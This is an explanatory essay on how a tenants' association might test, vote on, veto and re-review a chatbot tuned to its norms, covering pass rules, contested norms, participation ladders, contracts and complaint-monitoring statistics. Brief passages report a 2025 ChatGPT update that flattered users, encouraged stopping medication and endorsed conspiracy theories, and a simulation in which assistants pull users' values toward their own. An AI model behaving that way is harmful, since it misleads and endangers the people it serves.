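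The stricter side varied by post as well as by group. Asian annotators accepted a remark that all Asians love kung fu movies, which the outsiders called toxic. But they objected to a post about keeping "them" from coming here in the first place, while the outsiders accepted it. An average over all six ratings would hide both differences.

The 27.5 per cent shouldn't be read as purely a difference between groups, because two panels of three drawn from the same group would also disagree quite often. If each person independently has an 80 per cent chance of calling a post toxic, the majorities of two such panels will differ about 19 per cent of the time. Alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, so the annotators' ratings were far from uniform. Chance alone doesn't explain the results, though, because the ratings of members and outsiders differed statistically,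 and in consistent directions for several groups.

Missing information doesn't seem to explain the disagreements either. The researchers showed many of the posts again, adding a comment written by GPT-4o before and after each one. This reduced disagreement between members and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, possibly because the added context gave people more to disagree about.

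The tenants should break their panel's verdicts down in the same way, by norm and by group, to see whether the same people keep losing. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that an answer most people accept may still consistently fail a minority, and that a good average score will hide this. The association can't tell from a total of four violations in 181 answers that month-to-month tenants on the panel found eleven.

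### Three ways to count approval

Suppose the chatbot stays within the limit of four violations, and the association then asks all 300 members whether to adopt it. Group A is the 210 tenants with long leases, and 90 per cent of them approve. Group B is the 90 who rent month to month. They get most of the cash offers, and many of them think norm 7 makes the chatbot lecture people who have already decided. Only 40 per cent of group B approves. The chatbot gets 189 votes from group A and 36 from group B, a total of 225 out of 300.

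| Pass rule | Formula | Result | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | Σ (group's share of members × group's approval) | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% | Every member's vote has the same weight, and nobody has to define the groups |
| Lowest group's approval | Smallest approval in any group | 40% | A large group can't make up for a small group's opposition |
| Group-aware consensus | Product of all the groups' approvals | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Opposition in any group lowers the score, and so does lukewarm support in the others |

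With a two-thirds threshold, the chatbot passes easily on overall approval but fails on the other two measures. All three use the same votes, so choosing between them means deciding what the association owes group B.

Overall approval is the easiest rule to explain, but it would still be 70 per cent if everyone in group A approved and nobody in group B did. The lowest-group rule counts only the approval of the group that approves least, so the result in that case would be zero. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that used this rule, under the name "max-min bridging agreement", to rank statements for a policy. The same paper calls it a narrow notion of consensus. For example, group A's approval could fall from 90 to 41 per cent without changing the result.

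Group-aware consensus comes from Polis, the voting website that the US trial and CIP's communities used. In *Group Informed Consensus*, the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, defends multiplying the groups' levels of support as a safeguard against the tyranny of the majority. One small group united against a statement can keep its score low even when every other group supports it unanimously. The measure therefore tends to favour statements with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group over ones that a few large groups could push through by themselves.

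The product is hard to interpret as a pass mark for a model, though. Two groups that both approve at 60 per cent also score 0.36, so an association where everyone is mildly doubtful would get the same result as one where a third of the members feel ignored, although the two need different remedies.

The score also falls as the number of groups rises, even if nobody changes their mind. If 90 per cent of each group approves, the score is 0.81 with two groups, 0.66 with four and 0.43 with eight. This matters a lot when someone borrows a cut-off from elsewhere, but not when Polis ranks statements, because every statement in the same vote is scored across the same groups.

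The 0.723 threshold in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the obvious one to borrow, is the score the ranking had reached when Huang and colleagues had their 95 ideas. They say they had no "true" reference point for a threshold. The approval it requires also depends on the number of opinion groups. Their study had two, which they found by mapping participants' votes and clustering those who voted alike. If groups are equally supportive, 0.723 requires 85 per cent approval in each of two groups, or 92 per cent in each of four.

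On a small panel, the cut-off can be impossible to reach. The Computational Democracy Project recommends adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total, so that a group with very few votes doesn't get an extreme score. If the organisers divided a panel of 24 into four groups of six and every member approved the chatbot, each group would score (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 0.875. The product of the four scores would be 0.59, so the chatbot would be rejected despite unanimous approval.

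Taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of groups, solves part of this. It gives a kind of average approval, which is 0.6 for groups A and B and 0.9 for any number of groups at 90 per cent. But whoever draws the groups can still change the result. If someone divides group B by age into 45 tenants with 60 per cent approval and 45 with 20 per cent, the same 36 people approve, but the lowest group's approval drops from 40 to 20 per cent and group-aware consensus from 0.36 to 0.11. Clustering people by their votes, as Polis does, is a good way to discover unexpected disagreements. For a pass rule, though, the association should name the groups before the vote, so that nobody can redraw them to change the outcome.

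Rules that protect groups also need enough people in each group. If a panel had six members from each of four groups, and 80 per cent of every group approved of the chatbot, there would still be a 34 per cent chance that, by luck, half or fewer of the panel members from at least one group approved. The lowest-group rule would then mark the chatbot down because of which members were drawn. This is a good reason to apply the rule to a vote of the whole membership and not to the panel.

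For the tenants, it seems best to require both two-thirds approval overall and at least half in every group named in advance. Members can understand both conditions without a formula, and a failure shows where the problem is. Here the chatbot meets the overall condition but fails in group B, so the association knows to talk to that group's members next.

### Settled, contested and underdetermined norms

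If group B's objection is to norm 7 itself, retraining the chatbot to follow it more closely will make things worse. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft and colleagues propose recording such disagreements in the constitution by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has survived deliberation without material objection, and most provisions should be settled. A contested provision is one on which informed members still disagree after discussion. The constitution includes a primary version and one or more minority versions of it, noting who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open, for instance because the law differs between the places where people will use the model.

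Anyone may ask for a provision to be marked as contested, but the person who asks has to show three things:

- the disagreement persists after informed deliberation
- it belongs to a constituency, and not just to scattered individuals
- it concerns what ought to happen, and evidence couldn't settle it

The dispute about the woman with the new flat could meet all three tests. Members still disagree after reading the lawyer's note, the objectors are mostly month-to-month tenants, and no fact about housing law determines how much an adult's decision should count. A dispute over whether refusing tonight forfeits the $1,500 would fail the third test. If eight panel members disliked norm 7 for unrelated reasons, their disagreement would fail the second test, even though the number of objectors would be the same.

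Beltoft and colleagues put the burden of proof on the proposer so that people don't use the marking to avoid hard decisions. They also want the same body to write both the majority and minority versions, because a different drafter might write the minority's version badly. The second test is harsh on a member who has a good objection but no group behind her. Her reasons should at least go into the record, where they may persuade others.

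The review also takes time. In the simulation, the committee could handle 20 items per round, and it correctly granted only 82 per cent of genuine claims of dissent even when no bad actors took part. When bad actors flooded it with false claims, that share fell to an average of 46 per cent across all runs, mostly because genuine claims were lost in the queue. The probabilities are invented, but the problem is real for the tenants, who have twelve norms and few free evenings. They could require ten signatures before reviewing a claim.

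The proposal doesn't specify how a model should behave when members disagree about a norm. The model could describe the range of reasonable positions, follow the primary version while keeping minority versions available where they apply, or refer the question to a person. An acceptance test must specify the expected behavior, because otherwise the panel wouldn't know what to count. The tenants could write the following requirements into their test.

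| Marking | What the chatbot must do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Follow the norm as written | It tells a tenant to ignore a court summons |
| Contested | Behave in the way the association has chosen for that norm, and treat no recorded position as unreasonable | It tells the woman that nobody sensible would sign without a lawyer |
| Underdetermined | Stay within the law and any other fixed limits, and find out what the answer depends on | It states a notice period without asking which city the tenant lives in |

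If a norm is contested, an answer should not count as a violation merely because it follows a version that some panel members voted against. If the chatbot is supposed to describe both positions, members of each group should check whether it has described theirs fairly. The association also has to decide which norms to mark as contested before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, a vendor whose chatbot violated norm 7 four times would have an incentive to claim that the norm was contested.

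Current models may find the last two rows difficult. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 per cent of the answers recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly, or 27.2 per cent including partial successes. Others looked cautious or accurate but skipped a necessary question or merged opposing positions into one. They designed this small set of prompts to expose such failures, so the results don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use. The results still suggest that the tenants should test whether a model handles these cases properly, instead of assuming that a generally good chatbot will.

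### Can a small group block a useful chatbot?

The strongest objection to protecting minorities is that a few members can block a model most members want. In the vote above, 225 tenants want the chatbot, but 54 tenants in group B, or 18 per cent of the association, are enough to stop it. If the association had named a group of ten, six people could overrule the other 294. Without the chatbot, a tenant who gets a cash offer at nine in the evening, when the advice line is closed, will go without help, and she may well belong to group B.

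One answer is to give a group a veto that grows with its size. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes a version called the proportional veto core, in which x per cent of the people can veto x per cent of the alternatives. Suppose the vendor can offer ten versions of the chatbot, from one that insists on legal advice to one that only fills in forms. A united group B could strike out the three versions it found most harmful. The 54 objectors alone could strike out one, which would protect them from the worst version while still letting the association have a chatbot.

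*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026) argues that, to prevent harm, a small group with strong shared objections should be able to rule out an option even if other people would gain a lot from it. The strength of this veto can be adjusted, and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) presents a family of rules with a single setting that trades majority power against minority protection. These are mathematical results about voting, and no community has yet used them to choose a model. The rules also need more than two options to be useful here. When the only options are yes and no, 18 per cent of the options is less than one, so the objectors get no veto.

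For a yes-or-no vote, the association could soften the lowest-group rule. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* proposes giving each group the weight

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

where a is the group's approval, b is the lowest approval in any group and s is the group's share of members. (This α is just a setting and has nothing to do with Krippendorff's.) If the score is a weighted average, setting α to 0 and β to 1 produces the overall approval of 75 per cent. Raising α to 2 gives dissatisfied groups more weight and lowers the score to 63 per cent, and a very large α brings it down to the lowest group's 40 per cent. The formula makes the compromise explicit, but few tenants would be able to say why α should be 2, and anyone who knew the votes could pick the value that suited them.

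Separate versions may work better. The association could keep norm 7 as it stands for most people and give group B the minority version, under which the chatbot mentions the clinic once and then helps with the form. But a tenant's lease is a poor guide to what she wants, since 40 per cent of group B approved the original. The chatbot could more simply ask everyone whether they want help deciding or only help with the paperwork. Each version would need its own test, which could mean another 181 answers. Separate versions also work only where people can get different answers without affecting one another. Neighbours negotiating jointly with a landlord, for example, can't follow two opposite strategies.

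The association can also adopt the chatbot for fewer purposes. If group B's objections are all about cash offers to leave, members could vote separately on repairs, rent and those offers. Both groups might approve the chatbot for repairs and rent, while the advice line continues to handle the offers. This gives most tenants most of the benefit, and it is probably the best place to start for this dispute. This approach fails when the objection applies to everything the chatbot does, for example if group B doesn't trust the vendor with its members' conversations.

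If none of these remedies is available, what the group stands to lose should matter. Even a very small group has a good claim to block the chatbot if it would suffer a serious harm it can't avoid. The claim is much weaker if its members simply dislike a chatbot they are free not to use. Whether the group's refusal has any effect depends on what the association has agreed with the vendor.

### What neutral judgments do and don't show

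A norm is contested when members who have reached a judgment disagree with each other. A neutral judgment means that one person couldn't choose, so a high share of them, like the one in Montréal, doesn't show that a norm is contested. If all 24 panel members say they can't decide whether an answer violates a norm, they agree completely. The norm may well be contested if twelve find a violation and twelve don't, even though nobody was neutral.

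A high share of neutral judgments shows that the test has left something undecided, and the organisers can look for the reason much as they would with a split verdict. If most members reach a verdict once the organisers add missing context and ask again, the lack of context was the reason. If the neutral judgments cluster near the end of each session, members were probably tired. If they come mainly from one group and persist when its members are rested and fully informed, those members may be torn between two things they value, or may not want to say what they think. Private interviews would be a better way to find out which than more judging.

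Neutral judgments can also change what a vote means. Group-aware consensus uses the share of members who agree, so a neutral vote lowers the score as much as an objection. The 40 per cent approval in group B could mean that 36 tenants approve the chatbot and 54 reject it, or that 36 approve, 18 reject and 36 can't decide. All three pass rules give the same results in both cases. But in the second case, twice as many members approve as object, and a month's trial might do more to settle the matter than a new version of norm 7.

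## Who can reject the model, and can the verdict be reopened?

Suppose the panel finds seven violations in the 181 answers, three over the limit. The chatbot has failed the tenants' test, but the vendor could still switch it on unless the verdict is binding. A binding verdict is one that the developer, or whoever puts the model into use, must follow. None of the trials of norm-tuned models gave its judges the power to issue one, so the tenants have to learn about binding verdicts mainly from town planning and from disputes over other kinds of AI.

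### From being heard to having the last word

Planners have long sorted public participation by how much power it gives people, following *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* describes eight rungs. The examples in the last column apply them to the tenants' situation.

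| Rung | What people can do | What it would mean for the tenants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | The vendor lists them as advisers and shows them nothing |
| 2. Therapy | Have their attitudes corrected | Members who complain get a course on trusting AI |
| 3. Informing | Hear what others have decided | A leaflet announces the launch |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | The vendor surveys members, then does as it likes |
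| 5. Placation | Advise from a few seats on a board | Two tenants sit on the vendor's board of nine |
| 6. Partnership | Share decisions under rules neither side can change alone | The chatbot needs approval from both sides |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto | A failed test keeps the chatbot off |
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | The association owns the chatbot and hires the developer |

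Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Activity on the lower rungs can look like influence. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and an observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A vote on twelve norms that few people would oppose has the same weakness if the vendor alone decides what to do with the results.

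A community's veto may itself be subject to a veto. Residents in Philadelphia won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee of their Model Cities programme, and more than $20,000 a month for staff and organising. The committee could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents' organisation, but federal law gave the council a final veto. The residents believed they had enough support in the neighbourhood to bargain over any late objections, though this advantage was political, not legal. The tenants should therefore ask who could overrule their panel, and on what grounds.

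They should also ask early, because the association has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of these, angry residents had forced the negotiations.

AI developers have mostly given the public little power. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position*, a paper arguing for a "right to AI", that people who use AI systems are usually only informed or consulted. Beltoft and colleagues classify the public input in their own proposal as largely tokenism, but they still see value in it because it can reveal problems that experts would miss. They want a body with delegated authority to make the decisions, and they accept that reserving most of its seats for developers would protect it from bad actors but reduce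 citizens' power.

### Where a binding no comes from

A community can get the power to refuse from ownership, a contract, a law, or control of the place where the model would run.

Ownership gives a community the most complete power to reject a model. A community that holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can turn down an update and keep running the version it accepted. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the vendor can change or retire that version. Owning data gives a community less power. It can stop a developer from training on its recordings or examples, but not from training on other data.

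A contract is more realistic for most groups. The clauses that Mushkani drafted for cities in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* require vendors to state the intended and forbidden uses, allow independent audits, log outputs, and give notice of updates. They also set out what triggers a pause or a return to an earlier version, and how the system will be shut down. The tenants' contract could say:

*The vendor will not offer the chatbot to members until the panel has recorded a pass under the attached test. The vendor will not change the underlying model without 30 days' notice. If the association suspends the chatbot, the vendor will withdraw it or restore the last accepted version within 24 hours.*

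A lawyer should check the wording, and the contract should make part of the payment depend on the model passing. Otherwise the association's only remedy may be a lawsuit it can't afford.

A law can require somebody's approval, as the Model Cities legislation required approval from city councils. Such a law binds even a vendor who never agreed to it, but a tenants' association can't pass one.

The association controls its own website and telephone number, so it can decline to use the chatbot on either, whatever the vendor thinks of the test. This is probably the tenants' strongest power, but the vendor can still sell the same chatbot to a neighboring landlord or offer it to tenants directly.

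People with none of these powers can still refuse to use the model, as many members of CIP's three communities apparently did. This power is weaker because each person acts alone and usually doesn't tell the developer why. It also depends on having an alternative, such as the telephone advice line.

### A panel that recommends and a council that decides

Mushkani draws on two projects in Montréal to propose a way for cities to review AI systems that score streets or generate pictures of public spaces. The review covers a system's whole life. At each of five stages, the city has to authorise the next step, and certain findings should trigger a pause.

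| Stage | What the city authorises | Examples of pause triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Starting the design | The plan reduces contested values to a single score |
| Designing | Building or buying the system | Residents have no way to challenge it |
| Building | A pilot | Error rates are unacceptable for some groups or areas |
| Using | Continuing or expanding | Use goes beyond what the city approved, or complaints cluster |
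| Maintaining | Renewing, revising or ending | The system's behaviour drifts, or neutral judgments stay frequent |

A standing panel of residents, which Mushkani calls a deliberative cell, keeps a public record of which criteria people agree on and which they contest. For example, if complaints come mainly from a neighbourhood that the street images barely cover, the panel can recommend a pause. If the city agrees, it suspends the system or restores an earlier version until a new review is complete. A memo records the evidence, the version restored and what has to happen before the system can return. Residents can also complain directly or use an independent appeals route.

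The panel only makes recommendations, while a committee of the elected council authorises high-impact uses and any change of scope. In Arnstein's terms, this is closer to placation than to delegated power, although Mushkani defines the right to AI in *The urban right to AI* as including the authority to "contest, revise, and decommission" systems. The arrangement is consistent with that definition only if the council acts on what residents tell it. Mushkani acknowledges that the design depends on the city's willingness to share authority and money, and leaves open whether anyone would use the pause powers in practice.

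The panel would be much stronger if the city let it suspend a system for 30 days. The system would then stay off unless the council lifted the suspension and published its reasons within that time. Elected councillors would keep the final decision, but they could no longer reject a recommendation by leaving it off the agenda.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the people at risk should hold the veto. Their subject is military uses of AI research, where affected communities include people under surveillance and people living where armies use autonomous weapons. The veto would apply to the transfer and use of research, not to inquiry or publication. Using it would require a trigger known in advance, such as credible evidence of military use, and the process would include collective decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation.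 Universities could write the veto into contracts and funders into grants without waiting for a treaty.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who can say no | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Military and other abusive uses of AI research | Bodies on which affected communities hold decision-making power | Hostile groups could capture them |
| Mushkani | City systems for public space | A council committee, advised by residents | The council can turn the advice down |
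| Beltoft and colleagues | The text of an AI constitution | A joint committee of developers and citizens | It rules on norms, not on the finished model |
| Dai and colleagues, on individual reports | Systems already in use | Whoever runs the reporting scheme | A company that runs its own scheme can ignore the results |

None of the four gives a community a numerical limit that a model must meet before release. Under Mushkani's trigger of "unacceptable" error rates, for example, someone has to decide what is acceptable after seeing the rates. The tenants' limit of four violations in 181 answers would fill that gap, as long as the contract refers to it.

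### Communities that refused, and one that was only asked

The best-known recent refusal by a community came from Wikipedia's volunteer editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, wanted to show machine-generated summaries at the top of articles. The idea followed 2024 conference discussions about making articles easier to understand, according to ITC.ua's *Wikipedia suspends AI article summarization project*. Lee (2025), in *Wikimedia pauses AI summaries trial after backlash*, reports that the foundation planned a two-week trial. When it announced the trial in June 2025, editors responded with dozens of comments such as "Absolutely not". One warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The foundation paused the trial.

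The editors had no formal veto over the summaries. Their power presumably came from the foundation's need for volunteers to write and maintain the articles. They also rejected the idea of the summaries without having agreed on a test of their quality, and the foundation can end the pause.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has firmer control because it holds recordings of the Māori language under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and decides who may use them and for what purpose. It has turned down a company that offered to pay for language data. But the licence covers only Te Hiku's own archive, so it could not prevent OpenAI from training its speech recognition system, Whisper, on web audio that included more than a thousand hours of Māori.

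Neither case involved a model tuned to a community's norms. The editors objected to a feature that wasn't based on their norms, and Te Hiku controls what goes into a model rather than judging its outputs.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, was closer to the tenants' situation. About 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its rules and, where the two differed, changed some rules and declined or postponed other changes. Participants saw outputs, unlike the people who wrote the norms in *Collective Constitutional AI*, but OpenAI chose which of their views to adopt. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and participants could not have used it to reject a model.

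Users with no formal role have gotten a model withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people soon posted examples of it encouraging users to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI restored the previous version about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the fault was easy to demonstrate and the examples were often funny, so they spread quickly online. A chatbot that gives bad advice to thirty month-to-month tenants will probably never attract that much attention.

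### Should the panel have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is that testing without one may do harm. A vendor can advertise that 24 tenants reviewed its chatbot without mentioning that they failed it. Arnstein made the same complaint about participation without power, which lets officials say they considered all sides while only some benefit. Sahoo and colleagues describe how institutions come to treat a documented ethics review as fulfilling their responsibility, even when it changed nothing. Beltoft and colleagues accept this risk, which they call participation washing, and say they can only urge developers to take contributions seriously. The tenants have more leverage because they have a contract to negotiate.

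Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of how responsibility gets lost. If n people or organisations each have a share of the responsibility, and each link between them holds with probability α, the enforceable part is

αⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

With six actors and α at 0.95, that is 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13 per cent. In the model, a veto raises the figure to 100 per cent by assumption, so the size of the improvement isn't evidence that vetoes work. The formula does describe a situation the tenants might recognise, though. The vendor may blame the company that made the base model, which may blame the wording of the norms. If a clause keeps the chatbot off until the panel approves it, the tenants don't have to settle that argument first.

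One argument for giving the panel only an advisory role is that some organisations have legal duties they can't hand over. A hospital remains responsible for its patients even if a panel approves an unsafe chatbot, and Mushkani and colleagues accept that legal accountability and technical oversight may limit participation in healthcare and criminal justice. Panel members may also lack the expertise to see that a kind answer is medically dangerous. Their decision can also affect people who have no seat on the panel. If a panel of city residents rejects a translation tool because its tone is poor, people who speak none of the city's main languages may lose the most.

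Arnstein lists objections to community control that also apply here: it can be more expensive and less efficient, split up services, clash with professional standards, and let opportunists from within the community take over. She also warns that a community can win control of a programme without enough money to make it work. The tenants would be in that position if they could reject every chatbot but couldn't pay for another round of training or keep the advice line open.

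Most of these objections are weaker against a narrow veto. The hospital's duty is a reason to let its doctors block a model the panel likes, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should be free to use one the panel has rejected, unless the law requires it to. A model can need approval from both the doctors and the panel. Likewise, the tenants' lawyer could block a chatbot that gives illegal advice, even if members like its tone.

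Giving 24 tenants power over whether a vendor may release a model at all would affect people outside the community, which is a good reason not to do it. Those people have much less claim to a say in whether the association puts the model on its own website. The tenants' veto should therefore cover one version of the model, in one place, for a stated list of uses.

If the panel rejects the chatbot before launch, the advice line carries on as before. Once members depend on the chatbot, rejecting an update may leave them with an old version that has a security hole. The contract should therefore let the vendor make urgent security repairs and submit them to the panel afterwards, within a fixed time. It should define "urgent" narrowly enough to exclude changes such as a new personality.

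On balance, the tenants should make a failed test binding, so that the association's officers can't switch on a chatbot the panel has failed. If the panel passes the chatbot, the whole membership should still vote on it, under the rules that protect smaller groups. Promising to accept these terms puts a vendor at a disadvantage if its competitors don't have to, so the association should require the promise from every vendor that bids.

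### Verdicts between yes and no

A panel that can only accept or reject will sometimes accept a chatbot it dislikes because it doesn't want to lose the chatbot altogether. The panel needs other options, each with a deadline and a rule about what happens in the meantime.

| Verdict | When it fits | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The norm is clear and the answers break it | The vendor changes the model, and the panel judges answers to fresh questions |
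| Rewrite a norm | The answers follow the wording, but members dislike them | Norm authors approve a new text, the vendor applies it, and the panel tests again |
| Restrict use | The violations concentrate in one kind of question | The chatbot hands those questions to a person, and the panel checks that it does |
| Trial period | The panel can't decide on too many answers | Volunteers use the chatbot for a fixed time, then members vote |

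Suppose five of the seven violations involve documents a landlord wants signed. The obvious verdict is to restrict the chatbot to other questions and ask the vendor to retrain it for questions about such documents. Before passing the chatbot for the permitted uses, the panel should draw more questions about repairs and rent until it again has 181 within those uses. If it simply dropped the five violations and counted the other two as a pass, it would be choosing which questions to count after seeing the results, and the sample would be smaller than the one for which the tenants set the limit.

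The handover also needs a test. If the software has to detect that a question is about signing, it will miss some, especially when the tenant never uses the word. The panel could try 59 questions about signing, each worded differently. If the software hands all of them to a person, the tenants can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent of questions like these.

The chatbot should switch off on the last day of the trial unless members vote to keep it, because a trial that continues unless somebody objects is effectively a launch.

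The vendor should also be able to challenge a rejection on limited grounds, such as that the organisers tested the wrong version of the model, a panelist worked for a competitor, or the lawyer's note was wrong. It shouldn't be able to appeal just because it thinks the panel was too strict, since the association appointed the panel to make that judgment. Someone independent of both the association and the vendor could hear the appeal and order a new test.

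### When an acceptance runs out

A pass applies to a particular model, set of norms and use. If any of these changes, the evidence for the pass no longer applies.

A change of base model is the easiest to overlook, because the norms can stay word for word the same. In Bell and colleagues' draft-checking tests, one model broke the same principles almost four times as often as another. A vendor that replaced the better model with the worse one could truthfully tell the tenants that their norms were still in place. Mushkani would require a new review for any material change to a model's behaviour or to the criteria. Deciding what is material is difficult, and the vendor shouldn't be the one to do it. The tenants could put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers themselves.

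Norms change too, even when nobody edits them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, models people whose values move over time and assistants that try to keep up. At each step, an assistant updates its picture M of a person's values V by a fraction λ of the difference:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

If the person's values shift by a steady amount v at each step, the assistant's picture of them ends up v ÷ λ behind. When λ is 0.1, that lag equals ten steps of change. When λ is zero, which resembles a list of norms that nobody revises, the gap keeps growing.

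In the same model, the assistant also pulls people back towards its older picture of them, a danger the researchers call value lock-in. If something similar happened to the tenants, members who used the chatbot every day might gradually accept its tone, and their panel would pass answers that would have annoyed them a year earlier. The model is a simulation, and the researchers assumed the strength of the pull, but they cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Each new panel should therefore include a few members who rarely use the chatbot.

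Changes in how the chatbot is used are usually easier to notice. The association might open it to tenants in another city, where notice periods differ, or connect it to a tool that sends letters to landlords. Passing a test on explaining how to ask for repairs is weak evidence that the chatbot will write and send the demand well.

There is also a democratic argument for giving acceptance an end date. Dai and colleagues point out that consent to a government is ongoing because citizens can withdraw it later, and they think the same should hold for AI systems. The tenants could let every acceptance lapse after a year unless members renew it, so that nobody would have to work up the courage or collect signatures to reopen the question.

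A full test costs $2,160 for the panel alone, so running one every time the vendor changes something would be expensive. For small updates, the panel could first judge 60 fresh answers and accept the new version if it finds no violations. If it finds any, the version must pass the full test on 181 other answers. Five members judging each of the 60 answers for two minutes would cost the association about $200. However, a bad version would be more likely to get through because it has two chances to pass. A chatbot that breaks the norms in 5 per cent of its answers would pass about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent under the full test alone.

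### Turning complaints into a test

Some problems will appear only when people use the chatbot, and the first sign will be a complaint. One complaint may be due to chance, but twenty from the same kind of tenant may mean something is wrong with the model. It's hard to say how many similar complaints are enough to act on.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test that organisers can check after every report. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who could have reported. It raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the first share is more than β times the second. The organisers choose β in advance.

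Being over-represented among reports is not the same as suffering more harm, because some groups may simply complain more. Suppose that, for every harm it suffers, a group files at most b times as many reports as the average. If the test finds that the group is over-represented by at least β, then

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, for example, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. The organisers can't work out b from the reports alone, so they have to assume a value or estimate it another way.

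The test also has to cope with constant checking. If the tenants ran an ordinary significance test after each complaint and stopped at the first "significant" result, they would almost certainly get a false alarm if they kept going long enough. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating each report as a bet. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it, after every report, by

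1 + λ(x − βμ)

where μ is the group's share of users, x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the model of changing values.) If the group isn't over-represented by β, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. Organisers can therefore look as often as they like.

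Suppose the tenants watch two groups: month-to-month tenants, who are 30 per cent of users, and Spanish speakers, who are 10 per cent. They set β at 1.5 and accept a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Splitting that chance between the two groups gives each an alarm level of 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40. For month-to-month tenants, βμ is 0.45. With λ fixed at 0.5, each report from one of them multiplies the stake by 1.275, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.775. If 21 of the first 26 reports come from month-to-month tenants, the stake is about 46, so the alarm has gone off. If 15 do, the stake is about 2.3, even though 15 of 26 is nearly twice their share of users. The full method adjusts λ as reports arrive, which helps it detect a real problem sooner.

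#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, that Americans and their doctors had filed after COVID-19 vaccinations. Researchers already knew that young men had the highest risk. Dai and colleagues asked how soon the tests would have found this if someone had run them from the start on 29 groups defined by age and sex.

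With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. A simpler test flagged the young men after 34 reports, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only approximately. In 100 random orderings of the reports, the betting test found a harmed group within the first 100 reports about 80 times.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers had some help from hindsight because they already knew to look at myocarditis. They also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. The law requires doctors and manufacturers to report some vaccine problems, but nobody would have to report problems with the chatbot.

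For the second trial, the researchers used about 183,000 mortgage applications that three large US lenders had refused in 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. No applicants had filed reports, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways: people with healthier finances reported more often, everyone reported, or people with worse finances reported more often. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

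| Who reports | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.2 | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.8 | First flagged group's rate of harm compared with average, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 | 1.70 times |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 9,977 | 1.65 times |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 | 1.65 times |

These are averages for the betting test over 100 random orders, except that when β was 1.8 and mostly people with healthy finances reported, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in one order. The betting test found groups with a real problem even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm, but a modest increase in β made it far slower. The simpler test was less dependable. With β at 1.6 and mostly unfounded reports, the groups it flagged first suffered harm at only 1.05 times the average rate.

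#### What an alarm should set off

If members file two reports a month, the association will wait more than a year for the 26 it needs. It should collect them itself rather than depend on the vendor. Dai and colleagues note that a company running its own reporting scheme has the most information and can repair the system directly, but can also ignore what it learns. They contrast the US consumer finance agency's complaint database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned, with the vaccine database, which officials monitor for patterns. The association should look for patterns too, and decide beforehand what it will do when it finds one.

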